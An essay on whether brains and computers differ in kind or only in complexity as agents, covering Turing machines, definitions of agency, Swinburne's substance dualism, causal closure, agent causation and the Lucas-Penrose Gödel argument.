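# Do Brains and Computers Differ in Kind or Only in Complexity as Agents?

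## What would it mean for a brain and a computer to differ in kind?

Brains and computers both take in information, change their internal states and produce behaviour. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether they still differ in kind when it comes to acting and choosing, or whether a brain is the same kind of thing as a computer, only far more complex.

The usual argument for a difference is that a computer does what its circuits and program make it do, so it never had an alternative, and something without alternatives does not choose. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, analysed the word "could" because he expected that when he later wrote about AI, someone would object that a machine cannot make choices, since "it couldn't have done anything other than what it did".

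But if minds are physical, the same argument implies that people have no choice either, because a brain does what its neurons and their surroundings make it do. In *Free Will*, a chapter on the history of the idea, an imaginary household robot makes this point by telling its owners that their quarrel is "plain speaking from one machine to another". Anyone who thinks that people have choice and computers don't has to name some further difference between them.

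Before asking whether brains and computers differ in kind, we need to know which difference is in dispute. Richard Wilson tried to name a difference in kind in a letter to a British newspaper for academics. He was answering the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and he agreed with Dennett that there is no ghost in the machine. But he wrote that a robot's next state follows automatically from its current state and inputs, whereas neurons are analogue (their signals vary continuously) and can oscillate, and oscillation "defeats determinism". His letter mixes claims about material, computation and determinism, and some of these could be true even if others are false. Wilson himself allows that someone could build a brain from analogue silicon devices, which gives up the claim about material. The claim about oscillation also looks weak, because a pendulum oscillates and the textbook equation for it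 determines every later position.

### Rules, machines and determinism

An algorithm is a procedure that someone or something can follow without ingenuity, like long division. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, describes it as mechanical, stepwise and deterministic. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made this idea exact by describing a simple imaginary machine. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, which it reads one at a time. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that alternates between two states, writing 0 in one and 1 in the other and moving right each time. On a blank tape it prints 0101 and so on for ever.

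A Turing machine's current state and the symbol under its reading head determine what it does next. Turing contrasted it with a "choice machine", which needs an outside operator to decide some of its steps. (The computer scientist Gary Drescher later used the same term for a mechanism that selects an action by how desirable the result of each option would be.) Turing also gave his machine an endless tape and unlimited time, so that no task counts as uncomputable merely because the machine ran out of room. A task is Turing-computable if some Turing machine can complete it, and most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis that nothing else is computable. The limits are much tighter in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some Turing-computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

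Turing then showed how to write the rules of any such machine as a string of symbols on a tape. A universal machine reads that string, finds the rule that fits the current state and symbol, writes out the result, and repeats. One fixed machine can therefore simulate any other, which is why a single laptop can run both a spreadsheet and a chess program. Whether a computer can choose therefore depends partly on which program it is running.

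Determinism is the claim that the state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (2000) illustrated the idea with small automata. Each obeys an equation of the form a(t + 1) = A(a(t), s(t)), so its current state and the signals reaching it determine its next state. If the automaton is the whole world, it receives no outside signals, and its current state alone determines the next one. A program can be deterministic in this way even if the wider world is not.

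Counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something were different, can be true of deterministic systems. McCarthy's example is a driver who has just overtaken someone on a hill. If another car had come over the top at that moment, there would have been a head-on collision. This statement is true and useful although no car came, and it would still be true if the laws of nature had determined long ago that none would. Similarly, a chess program that captured a knight might have captured the queen instead if the queen had been unprotected. A system has counterfactual sensitivity if it is disposed to act differently when its situation, its goals or the consequences of its actions are different.

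Three philosophical positions supply the rest of the vocabulary. Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does in a system. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury normally causes and that normally causes wincing and avoidance. Functionalists usually add that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that different materials can carry out the same function, as an abacus, a set of gears and a transistor circuit can all add. Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) reports that almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a large survey described themselves as compatibilists. This does not prove compatibilism, but it does mean that a critic cannot simply assume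 determinism rules out choice.

### What counts as an agent

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that affects something else, including acid and sunlight. In a more useful sense, minimal agency is the capacity to select actions for the sake of what they would bring about. Some definitions are less demanding. For example, the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat.

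Most philosophers require more of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes what it calls the standard theory, in which an agent has beliefs, desires and intentions that cause its movements in the right way. Michael Bratman added planning, the ability to form lasting intentions and organise later conduct around them. Harry Frankfurt thought that persons also have desires about their own desires, such as a smoker's desire to be rid of the craving for cigarettes.

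*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives another richer definition, under which an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms that matter to its own continuation. A bacterium meets these conditions even though it has no beliefs. Philosophers often call this "minimal agency" too, which is confusing because it requires less of the mind than the standard theory does but much more of the body.

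Four cases help distinguish these definitions. The first is a thermostat, which turns the heating on whenever the temperature falls below a set point. It follows a situation-action rule, which links a situation directly to a response, regardless of the consequences.

The next example is a program that plays noughts and crosses from a look-up table, a stored list with one output for each possible input. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and a programmer can store a move for every arrangement that needs one. The program finds the current position in the list and plays the move stored with it.

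A chess program that searches ahead lists the legal moves, tries each one on an internal copy of the board, scores the resulting position, and plays the move with the best score.

For the remaining case, McCarthy imagines a person who drives to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home. Like the chess program, she compares outcomes, but her comparison includes how many options each action will leave her later. She can also say what she is doing and why.

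Even people who agree on these descriptions disagree about which systems have free will. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, credits the chess program with a simple kind of free will and denies it to the look-up program, because only the chess program works out the consequences of alternatives. List has a stricter standard. He reserves free will for systems whose behaviour we cannot adequately explain without treating them as choosers, and he thinks that people are such systems. The chess program does not qualify, because we can redescribe it as a function that takes each board position to the next, with no mention of choice, and lose nothing. The same is true of the thermostat.

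None of this settles whether a system is conscious or can be blamed for what it does. McCarthy holds that the chess programs of his day had choices without being conscious of having them. Conversely, someone lying still in pain is conscious without selecting any action. Moral responsibility requires something further. McCarthy discusses a man with schizophrenia who kills someone he imagines to be a CIA agent and is found not guilty by reason of insanity. The man may well have chosen his action for its result, so he can be an agent in the minimal sense without being to blame. List makes a similar point about animals, which can have free will in his sense but probably lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires.

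### Five claims inside "differ in kind"

The claim that brains and computers differ in kind can mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim that brains and computers differ in kind may be about what they are made of. The boldest version is that a mind includes something non-physical, which physicalism denies. A more modest version is that neurons have something that silicon lacks. Multiple realisability, the thesis that different materials can support the same mental state, challenges the modest version. Defenders of that version have to explain what neurons do that no other material could do, and their explanation would then be about function.

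The difference may instead be in computing power, meaning that a brain can reach answers that no Turing machine can. A brain that solved the same problems a million times faster than a computer would not differ in this way, because Turing's definition already allows the machine unlimited time.

A third possible difference is that a computer's present state and inputs determine its next state, while a brain's do not. But a computer can take some of its inputs from a Geiger counter, whose clicks physicists generally regard as random. The computer and counter together would then be nondeterministic too, so this criterion would group them with the brain, which is probably not what its proponents intend.

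Organisation, meaning how the parts of a system are causally arranged, does not neatly separate brains from computers. The same laptop can run the look-up program and then the chess program. If the difference between these programs matters to whether a system chooses, the dividing line is between kinds of program, and some computers may fall on the same side as people.

Lastly, the claim may be about life. A living cell makes and repairs the parts that keep it going, whereas a laptop does not make its own chips. The cell has organisational closure, meaning that its processes produce and maintain the conditions they depend on. Barandiaran and colleagues use very simple living systems as their model of an agent, but they say that the organisation they find there is not restricted to living organisms. If they are right, the claim is really about a demanding form of organisation, which an artificial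 system could in principle have.

### Three meanings of "only in complexity"

The opposite claim, that brains and computers differ only in complexity, is just as vague. It can mean that the brain has more parts, but more parts need not bring a new ability. A hotel's four hundred thermostats are no more able to compare the outcomes of their actions than a single thermostat is.

It can also mean more time and memory. A chess program given longer to run looks further ahead, even with the same code. Such resources may matter more than they seem to. The computer scientists Blum and Blum (2022) base their account of free will, for a robot in a deterministic world, on the fact that computation takes time.

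Greater complexity can also mean more of the same ability. McCarthy says that an automobile has no free will, a chess program has a minimal kind, and a human being has a lot. On this reading, the driver who wants to shop does what the chess program does, but over a wider range of outcomes. Even so, the automobile has no free will and the chess program has some, and that difference is not obviously a matter of degree.

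Critics of compatibilism have used the idea of a scale against it. *A reader asks a question about free will* (2013), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that a compatibilist who grants free will to a complicated computer must either grant it to a thermostat too or pick an arbitrary point on the continuum of "response devices". This assumes that any boundary must be arbitrary where differences come in small steps, but the theory of computation has a counterexample.

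A simple way to check whether brackets match, as they do in (()()) but not in ((), is to keep a count. The count starts at zero, goes up by one for each opening bracket and goes down by one for each closing bracket. The brackets match if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero.

Now suppose a device with fixed memory, which can be in only n different internal states, is given the task. It reads rows of only opening brackets, one of each length from 0 to n. There are n + 1 rows but only n states, so at least two rows, of lengths i and j with i smaller than j, leave the device in the same state. If i closing brackets follow each of these rows, the shorter row matches, but the longer one still has j − i brackets open. The device reads the same closing brackets from the same starting state, so it gives the same answer for both rows, and one of those answers is wrong.

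Extra memory only postpones the failure. Ten bits allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so the device must fail on some row that opens with at most 1,024 brackets; twenty bits raise that limit to about a million. A Turing machine that uses the same counting method can keep its count on the tape, so it works at any depth. Going from ten bits to twenty is a change of degree, but every device with fixed memory, however large, differs in kind from a machine with unlimited tape, and the boundary between them is not arbitrary.

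The example answers the general complaint about continua, but it does not give the compatibilist a boundary between systems that choose and systems that don't, and it does not separate brains from computers. Brains and laptops are both physically finite, so strictly speaking both have fixed memory, and both can extend it with outside help, such as pencil and paper for a person or another disk for a laptop.

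## Does choosing require something non-physical?

Substance dualism is the view that a person consists of a physical body and a non-physical soul or mind, and that the soul does the thinking and choosing. If this view is true, a computer lacks the part of us that chooses, and more memory or a better program would not supply it.

René Descartes gave the classic argument for this difference in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He thought that animals were machines and that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one, but that people could tell a mechanical human from a real one in two ways. First, the machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain spot, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as the dullest person can. Second, it might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, because a machine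 needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, while reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every situation. Descartes concluded that no machine could in practice have enough parts to act in all the circumstances of life as our reason makes us act.

Descartes's premise about parts was reasonable for clockwork, but Turing's universal machine shows that it is false in general, because one fixed mechanism can carry out any computable task if it reads the right instructions. His language test is also much less convincing now. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) argues that computation cannot produce consciousness, yet grants that in many practical settings nobody can distinguish the work of large language models from a competent person's. That doesn't prove that a machine could cope with every circumstance of life. But Descartes inferred the soul from an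 ability he thought machines must lack, and the inference weakens as machines acquire that ability.

### Swinburne's case for the soul

Substance dualism is now a minority view among philosophers, as Palmer (2013) observes in *Mind, Brain, and Free Will*, a review of work by Richard Swinburne, its best-known living defender. It still has able supporters, and Robinson (2021), in *The Revival of Substance Dualism*, credits Swinburne with making it a serious option again.

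Swinburne's main argument in *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?* (2021) does not depend on what machines can do. He starts from the sentence "while I am thinking my body is suddenly destroyed" and finds no contradiction in it. If I could go on existing without my body, he argues, then my body is not an essential part of me, and something else, which he calls the soul, must make me who I am.

The usual objection is that we can imagine such things only because we don't know what we are. People in 1700 could imagine water without hydrogen because they didn't know what water was. Swinburne replies that they could understand the word "water" without knowing what makes something water, but that anyone who understands "I" knows what it takes to be the person it refers to. This is the weakest step in his argument. I can't mistake myself for someone else when I think "I am in pain", but it doesn't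 follow that I know what I consist of.

Swinburne also argues from personal identity. He imagines a surgeon who plans to move the two halves of Alexandra's brain into two different skulls and then kill one of the resulting people. Alexandra must say beforehand which one will be killed. Swinburne (2021), in *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?*, thinks there must be a truth about whether she survives, even though each person would have half her brain. The philosopher William Hasker objected that this is "persuasion, not argument". A rival theory holds that survival comes in degrees, in which case whether she survives need not have a yes-or-no answer.

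Even if both arguments succeed, the soul might only watch what the body does, so Swinburne also needs to show that it acts freely. In *Précis of Mind, Brain, and Free Will*, Swinburne (2014) appeals to the principle that a basic belief is probably true unless there is evidence against it, which he calls the principle of credulity. When I raise my arm, it seems to me that I cause the movement without anything fully causing me to do so. Swinburne says that I should believe this, and that nobody is likely to prove otherwise, because any laws connecting minds with brains would be too complicated to establish. But I don't feel my neurons firing, so my decision would seem uncaused to me even if they determined it.

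### Choosing and deciding in Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church also holds that human freedom depends on the soul, but its view of the body differs from Swinburne's. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, says that free will belongs to the soul. It also says that spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being, and it rejects the picture of a soul housed in a body. Swinburne thinks he differs from Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian behind much of this teaching, almost entirely in terminology. But he also calls the body a non-essential part of the person, which is hard to reconcile with a single nature.

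The Vatican's note quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine "makes a technical choice among several possibilities" using fixed criteria or statistics, while human beings can also decide in their hearts. Deciding in this sense involves conscience and responsibility. So the note allows machines something close to minimal agency and reserves a richer kind for people.

Some of the Vatican's reasons for the distinction do not depend on the soul. AI systems lack a human body and a life in which to mature, and they ultimately pursue goals that people gave them. The Vatican also says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether later machines could, and only the doctrine of the soul would make the distinction permanent.

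Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). In a passage quoted on the website Spirituality & Practice, he treats our capacity to "choose and love freely" as a sign of human dignity and denies that any computational system could create a conscience. Talk About's commentary, *From Dignitatis Humanae to Magnifica Humanitas*, adds that he reserves moral judgment to human beings. Like the earlier note, these passages are more about conscience than about simply selecting actions.

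Not all Christians think their faith requires a separate soul. Metanexus' *Nonreductive Physicalism and Free Will*, a lecture by a Christian physicalist, cites the biblical scholar H. Wheeler Robinson, who argued in 1911 that the writers of the Hebrew scriptures were not dualists. In *Swinburne on Substance Dualism*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker likewise does not think we must be either "merely complicated machines" or souls that interact with bodies, which is the choice Swinburne offers at the start of his book.

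### Elisabeth's question

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul could move a body. She thought that one thing moved another by pushing it, which required contact and a surface, but Descartes had said that the soul has no extension in space. He answered that she should not model the soul's action on one body pushing another. People thought that heaviness moved a stone downwards, he said, without imagining that it pressed on the stone's surface. Elisabeth replied that she would find it easier to grant that the soul was material than that an immaterial thing could move a body.

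Elisabeth of Bohemia's objection was stronger in 1643 than it is now. Newton's theory of gravity got physicists used to forces that act without contact. Explanations in physics also end with basic laws, which have no further explanation, so Swinburne can say that the laws connecting souls with brains are basic too.

But gravity depends on where things are, and a soul has no location. If two people decide at the same moment to raise an arm, location can't explain why the first soul's decision moves the first body's arm and not the second's. Jaegwon Kim called this the pairing problem. Swinburne says that the brain sustains its soul and that the two interact under laws of nature, but he also holds that no law could determine which particular soul a foetus gives rise to. He accepts that science then can't explain why a particular soul is connected to a particular body, but to a physicalist this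 looks like the same problem.

### The argument from causal closure

The modern argument against the soul's influence avoids the question of how a soul could move anything. It asks whether there is anything left for the soul to do. It has three premises:

- **Closure:** every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or else earlier physical events fix its chances.
- **Action:** when someone acts, physical events occur, such as the contraction of muscles.
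- **No doubling:** these events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two snipers' bullets strike the victim at the same instant.

If all three are true, a choice that is separate from everything physical does not cause the muscles to contract. Without the premise about doubling, such a choice could still be a cause, but a redundant one, since the arm would have gone up anyway. (A related argument, the exclusion argument, threatens the physicalist's own claim that reasons make a difference.)

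It is hard to deny that choices cause bodily movements, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every deliberate movement had two separate causes. Most of the dispute is therefore about causal closure, the premise that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

Part of the support for it comes from the conservation of energy. Hermann von Helmholtz, a doctor and physicist who had measured the heat that frog muscles give off when they contract, stated the principle in 1847 while arguing against physiologists who believed in a vital force. If a soul pushed particles around in the brain, energy would seem to appear from nowhere. Taken alone, however, this argument begs the question. The energy of a system stays constant if nothing outside it acts on it, and the dualist believes that something outside the physical system does act on it.

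Physiology gives better evidence. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, based on the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. From measurements of those flows they calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second. They observed a speed of 21.2, which is close for a calculation that used only ordinary electricity and chemistry. Physiologists have not needed any force beyond the four fundamental ones that physicists recognise to explain what nerve tissue does.

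The evidence is incomplete, because experiments on isolated nerve fibres don't show what happens when a person chooses, and nobody has traced every cause of a deliberate act through a living human brain. But if a soul acts on the brain, some ion or molecule must behave differently than its physical surroundings would lead us to expect. Physiologists have studied the likely places for more than a century without finding such a deviation, which makes closure probable but not proven.

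Swinburne replies that no experiment could show that intentions never cause brain events. An experimenter might ask volunteers to flex a wrist and report when they first intended to do so, find brain activity before the reported time, and conclude that the intention did nothing. But she knows when the intention occurred only from the volunteers' reports, which are trustworthy only if the intentions helped to cause them, by way of memory and speech. So her evidence relies on the influence she denies. Swinburne extends the point to every scientific argument for closure.

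This is a good argument against someone who believes that intentions are non-physical and cause nothing. But a physicalist thinks that an intention is a brain state. Such a state can cause a report without violating closure, and the experimenter can trust the report. Swinburne's reply therefore works only if he has already shown that intentions are not physical.

Swinburne's argument for that depends on privileged access. He defines a mental event as one that the person having it can know about better than anyone else, by experiencing it, and a physical event as one that everyone can know about equally well. The philosopher Paul Snowdon suggested that a sufficiently complicated physical description of someone might entail that she is in pain. Swinburne answers that a doctor could then tell a patient who honestly denied being in pain that she was wrong, which he finds wildly implausible. But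 a physicalist can agree that the patient is always right about her pain. If her pain is a state of her brain, the doctor will not find that state when she isn't in pain, and a doctor who seems to find it is wrong about which state pain is.

### Shifting the odds at a synapse

The philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles looked for a place where a mind could act without adding energy. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, the first cell may or may not release a packet of the chemical that carries the signal across. Bishop and Nasuto explain that Eccles considered this release irreducibly random, so physics permits either outcome. The mind would then select one without having to exert any force.

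Eccles later developed a more detailed version with the physicist Friedrich Beck. They divided part of the cortex into bundles of about a hundred nerve cells, called dendrons, and linked each bundle to a mental unit called a psychon. They proposed that the psychon changes the probability that the bundle's synapses will release their packets, and that this release depends on quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb over.

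This proposal may be consistent with the conservation of energy, but it violates closure, because closure also requires physical causes to fix the probabilities of physical events. Suppose, for illustration, that the physical state of a synapse gives each impulse a 25% chance of releasing a packet. A thousand impulses should then produce about 250 releases, usually give or take about 30. If the mind raises the probability to 35%, the total should be about 350, a difference an experimenter could detect.

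Perhaps the mind keeps the total at 250 and only chooses which impulses succeed. Even then, the successes would have to come at the moments when the person's intention required them, and that pattern would also depart from the physical odds. If there were no such pattern, the mind would not be steering the body. Eccles deserves credit for a proposal that an experiment could in principle refute, but he and Beck postulated psychons without having detected any. (Whether quantum chance helps a chooser at all is a separate question.)

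### A patient who could not decide

Brain damage can disrupt a person's ability to choose while leaving other abilities largely intact. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a former accountant known as EVR. Surgeons had removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with parts of both frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and his memory was good. But he lost his job, went bankrupt after joining a risky business venture, and could spend hours trying to decide where to have dinner. He would compare the restaurants' menus, seating and atmosphere, and drive past each one to see how busy it was, but still be unable to pick one.

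A dualist can compare the brain to a piano. A pianist plays badly on a broken piano, but it doesn't follow that the piano composes the music. This analogy would fit a paralysed patient who had decided to move but couldn't get his body to obey. EVR, however, could walk, talk and drive, but could no longer reach a conclusion when he compared options, which is the part of choosing that one would most expect a soul to do.

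The dualist may answer that the soul needs the brain for deliberation as well. The Vatican similarly says that the human spirit does not normally exercise knowledge without the body. This view is consistent with EVR's case, but each part of deliberation that the dualist assigns to the brain leaves less for the soul to contribute.

### Agent causation without a soul

Someone may reject the soul and still think that a choice is more than one event causing another. On the standard theory of action, a driver's desire to shop on the way home and her belief that she needs the car to do so cause her to take it. Defenders of agent causation say that the driver herself causes her decision, and that her causing it can't be reduced to events inside her causing it. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor developed a modern version of this view in *Persons and Causes* (2000), in which the driver's reasons incline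 her towards a decision but she brings it about.

Swinburne agrees that a person, not an event, causes an intentional action, and he takes the person to be essentially a soul. O'Connor thinks the power to cause decisions can emerge without a soul, in a wholly physical organism with the right kind of complexity, although this power does not reduce to the powers of the organism's parts. But the argument from closure still applies to his theory. If the emergent power changes what the muscles do, then the physics of the parts does not determine what happens, or even how probable it is, and physiologists should eventually find the difference.

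The philosopher C. D. Broad raised another, older objection. The driver existed all morning, so her existence cannot explain why the decision occurred at eight o'clock and not at seven. The natural answer is that she was thinking about the shopping at eight, but that is an event, and it now seems to be the event, rather than the driver, that explains the decision. O'Connor can reply that the thought only gave her an opportunity and a reason, and that she used her power when she had both.

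Agent causation may not separate people from computers. According to Palmer, Swinburne holds that, strictly speaking, all causation is by substances, meaning things rather than events. On that view, a computer is also a substance that causes its output, so any difference between a person and a computer as agents must lie in their powers. If O'Connor is right that physical complexity can give rise to the power to choose, we would need to know which kind of complexity does so before ruling out that an artificial system could have that power.

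### How would a soul choose?

Suppose the driver does have a soul that makes her decisions. To choose the car for the shopping, the soul must register that she needs food, distinguish driving from cycling, and favour the one that gets her to the shop. If she had needed nothing, it would have favoured the bicycle. So the soul must have states that vary with her reasons and affect what it does.

A soul could work like the look-up program for noughts and crosses and never consider a consequence. It would be as non-physical as the driver's soul, but it wouldn't choose in the sense that hers does. The two souls differ in organisation, meaning how their states depend on one another and on the world. Being non-physical is therefore not enough for choosing, and the dualist still has to explain this organisation.

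In his *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Swinburne denies that a dualist has to explain how the soul has its capacities. Every theory treats some powers as basic, and physicists do not explain how one electron repels another. A defender of agent causation can add that looking for a mechanism inside the soul assumes that one event must always cause the next, which is the point in dispute.

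That is a fair answer to someone who insists on a hidden mechanism. But a short law describes how electrons repel each other, whereas a person's choices respond to an enormous variety of reasons. Swinburne expects "very many very detailed laws" connecting kinds of brain event with kinds of mental event. According to an Internet Infidels summary of his earlier book *The Evolution of the Soul*, he also thinks the soul has a structure, which relies partly on the brain. So the soul must be sensitive to reasons in a structured way, even if it has no parts and nothing explains its powers.

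The dualist can accept this and say that organisation is necessary for choosing but not sufficient, because it must also belong to a soul. This position is coherent, but the dualist still needs a reason to think that a physical system with the same organisation would not be choosing.

### Zombies

Some people think that consciousness is the reason choosing requires something non-physical. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers asked readers to imagine a zombie, a creature physically identical to a human being but with no experience. If such a creature is possible, he argued, the physical facts do not determine the facts about consciousness, and physicalism is false. Critics deny that we can really conceive of a zombie, or that conceiving of something shows that it is possible.

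Even if Chalmers is right that experience is non-physical, his argument gives us no reason to think that selecting an action for its results requires it. The driver's zombie twin has the same brain in the same state, and in the story its neurons obey the same physical laws, so its behaviour has the same physical causes as hers. It compares driving with cycling, in the sense that its brain goes through the same steps, and it takes the car. If it had needed no food, it would have taken the bicycle.

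The thought experiment is awkward for a dualist who believes that the soul moves the body. If Swinburne is right, the driver's soul is one of the causes of her movements, so a physical duplicate without a soul should soon stop behaving as she does. A zombie can keep behaving like her only if physical causes are enough. Someone may still say that the zombie doesn't choose, because it feels nothing when it takes the car, but that makes experience part of the definition of choosing.

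## Can a brain compute anything that a computer cannot?

Someone who doesn't believe in souls can still believe that brains have a power no computer could have. There are tasks that no program can complete, however long it runs, and perhaps a brain can complete some of them. If choosing required completing such a task, brains and computers would differ in kind as agents even though both are physical.

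The best-known task of this sort is the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If some program, H, could always tell, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to predict whether that program would stop with its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run for ever. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts D will do. H is then wrong about D, so no such program as H can exist.

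### What people can do by rote

The Church–Turing thesis doesn't settle whether a brain can compute anything that a computer cannot, though it is often taken to. The thesis is about what people can do by following fixed rules. Before electronic machines, a computer was a person who did calculations this way. Jack Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that these people followed effective methods. An effective method is an algorithm with a finite number of exact instructions, which a person can carry out in a finite number of steps with only paper and pencil. The thesis is that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by an effective method.

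Turing argued for this by considering the limits of a clerk doing a calculation. She can distinguish only a finite number of symbols and see only a limited number of squares of paper at once. Her next step depends on the symbols she sees and her state of mind, and Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation. His machine has a counterpart for each of these features, so it can do the same work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* reports that Alonzo Church and other logicians defined effective methods in quite different ways and were surprised to find that all the definitions covered the same functions.

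This is good evidence about clerks, but a machine might have some basic operation that no clerk could perform. Copeland's example is an accelerating Turing machine, which completes each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes a minute, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To solve the halting problem for a given program, it writes down "runs for ever", simulates the program, and changes the answer if the program stops. After two minutes the answer is correct. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but it follows a finite list of exact instructions, so only physics, not logic, could rule it out.

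### The Church–Turing fallacy

Many writers have missed this distinction. Paul and Patricia Churchland claimed in 1990 that Turing's results imply that a standard computer with enough memory and time could display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". But correctly answering whether any given program will eventually halt would be a systematic pattern, and no standard computer can do it. John Searle rejected the idea that the mind is a program, but he too thought it followed trivially from "Church's thesis" that a computer could simulate the brain.

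Copeland calls this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) explains that the thesis applies to a process only if it is already computable in the ordinary mathematical sense, so the thesis can't show that what a brain does is computable. The mistake is easy to make. Piccinini reports in a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, that he found it in an encyclopedia entry he had written.

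A conclusion about brains requires a further premise about the physical world. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish a modest thesis from a bold one. The modest thesis is that every function computed by a physical computing system is Turing-computable. It applies to brains only if brains compute, which is part of the dispute. The bold thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, whether or not that system computes, to any specified degree of accuracy.

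Piccinini thinks the bold thesis would be a "Pyrrhic victory" for anyone who wants to explain the mind as computation, because it would apply equally to the weather or a stomach. That is a fair objection to using the thesis to explain the mind. But the question here is whether a computer could do everything a brain does, and the bold thesis, if true, would be enough to show that it could, even if the brain is not a computer.

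*The Unexplained Intellect*, a post on the Brains Blog, argues for a version of the claim that a brain cannot compute anything a computer cannot, by adding to Turing's result the assumption that the laws of physics are mathematically well behaved. But an exact mathematical description does not guarantee computability, since the halting problem has one too. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found that even the standard wave equation can turn some computable starting conditions into results that are not computable. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such contrived conditions are unlikely to arise in nature, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places.

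Other physicists and logicians have tried to design a device, called a hypercomputer, that could compute things that a Turing machine cannot. One design uses a huge rotating black hole. A computer simulates a program without end, while a partner on a different path through space and time waits for a signal that the program has stopped. Gravity affects time in such a way that the computer's endless future fits into one hour for the partner. If the hour passes without a signal, the partner knows that the program never stops. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether physics permits such a device, and they leave both theses open.

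Brains are an easier case than the universe as a whole. They are small and warm, and Piccinini sees little reason to think that neural mechanisms have access to anything so exotic. What physiologists do know about neurons is computable, even by hand. When Hodgkin and Huxley predicted the speed of a nerve impulse, Huxley worked through the equations on a hand-cranked calculating machine, which is the kind of rote work Turing had in mind. A finished neuroscience may still need functions that no Turing machine can compute, as Copeland says, and a few theorists argue that life itself is not computable. But what neurons have so far been found to do provides no positive evidence for such functions. A computer could therefore probably simulate a brain, though the evidence for this comes from physics and physiology, not from Church or Turing.

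### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a human mind is not a Turing machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument in two books.

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions and rules of proof stated so exactly that a machine could print out the theorems one after another. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system S that can handle a moderate amount of arithmetic, a statement G about whole numbers that is true if and only if S cannot prove it.

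Suppose S did prove G. The proof would be a finite object that S could check, so S could also prove that G has a proof, which amounts to denying G. S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas's argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains it, applies this to minds:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a machine. The arithmetical truths she can produce are then the theorems of some formal system S.
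2. If S is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine never produces G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so she is not that machine.

Adding G to the machine's starting assumptions doesn't help, because the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument. He therefore offers the argument as a method for refuting any particular machine that someone proposes as a model of the mind.

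The main reply concerns the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that S is consistent. But S is supposed to be her own reasoning, and Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So unless she has some way of knowing that her own reasoning is consistent, she cannot conclude that G is true any more than the machine can. Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before Lucas published his paper.

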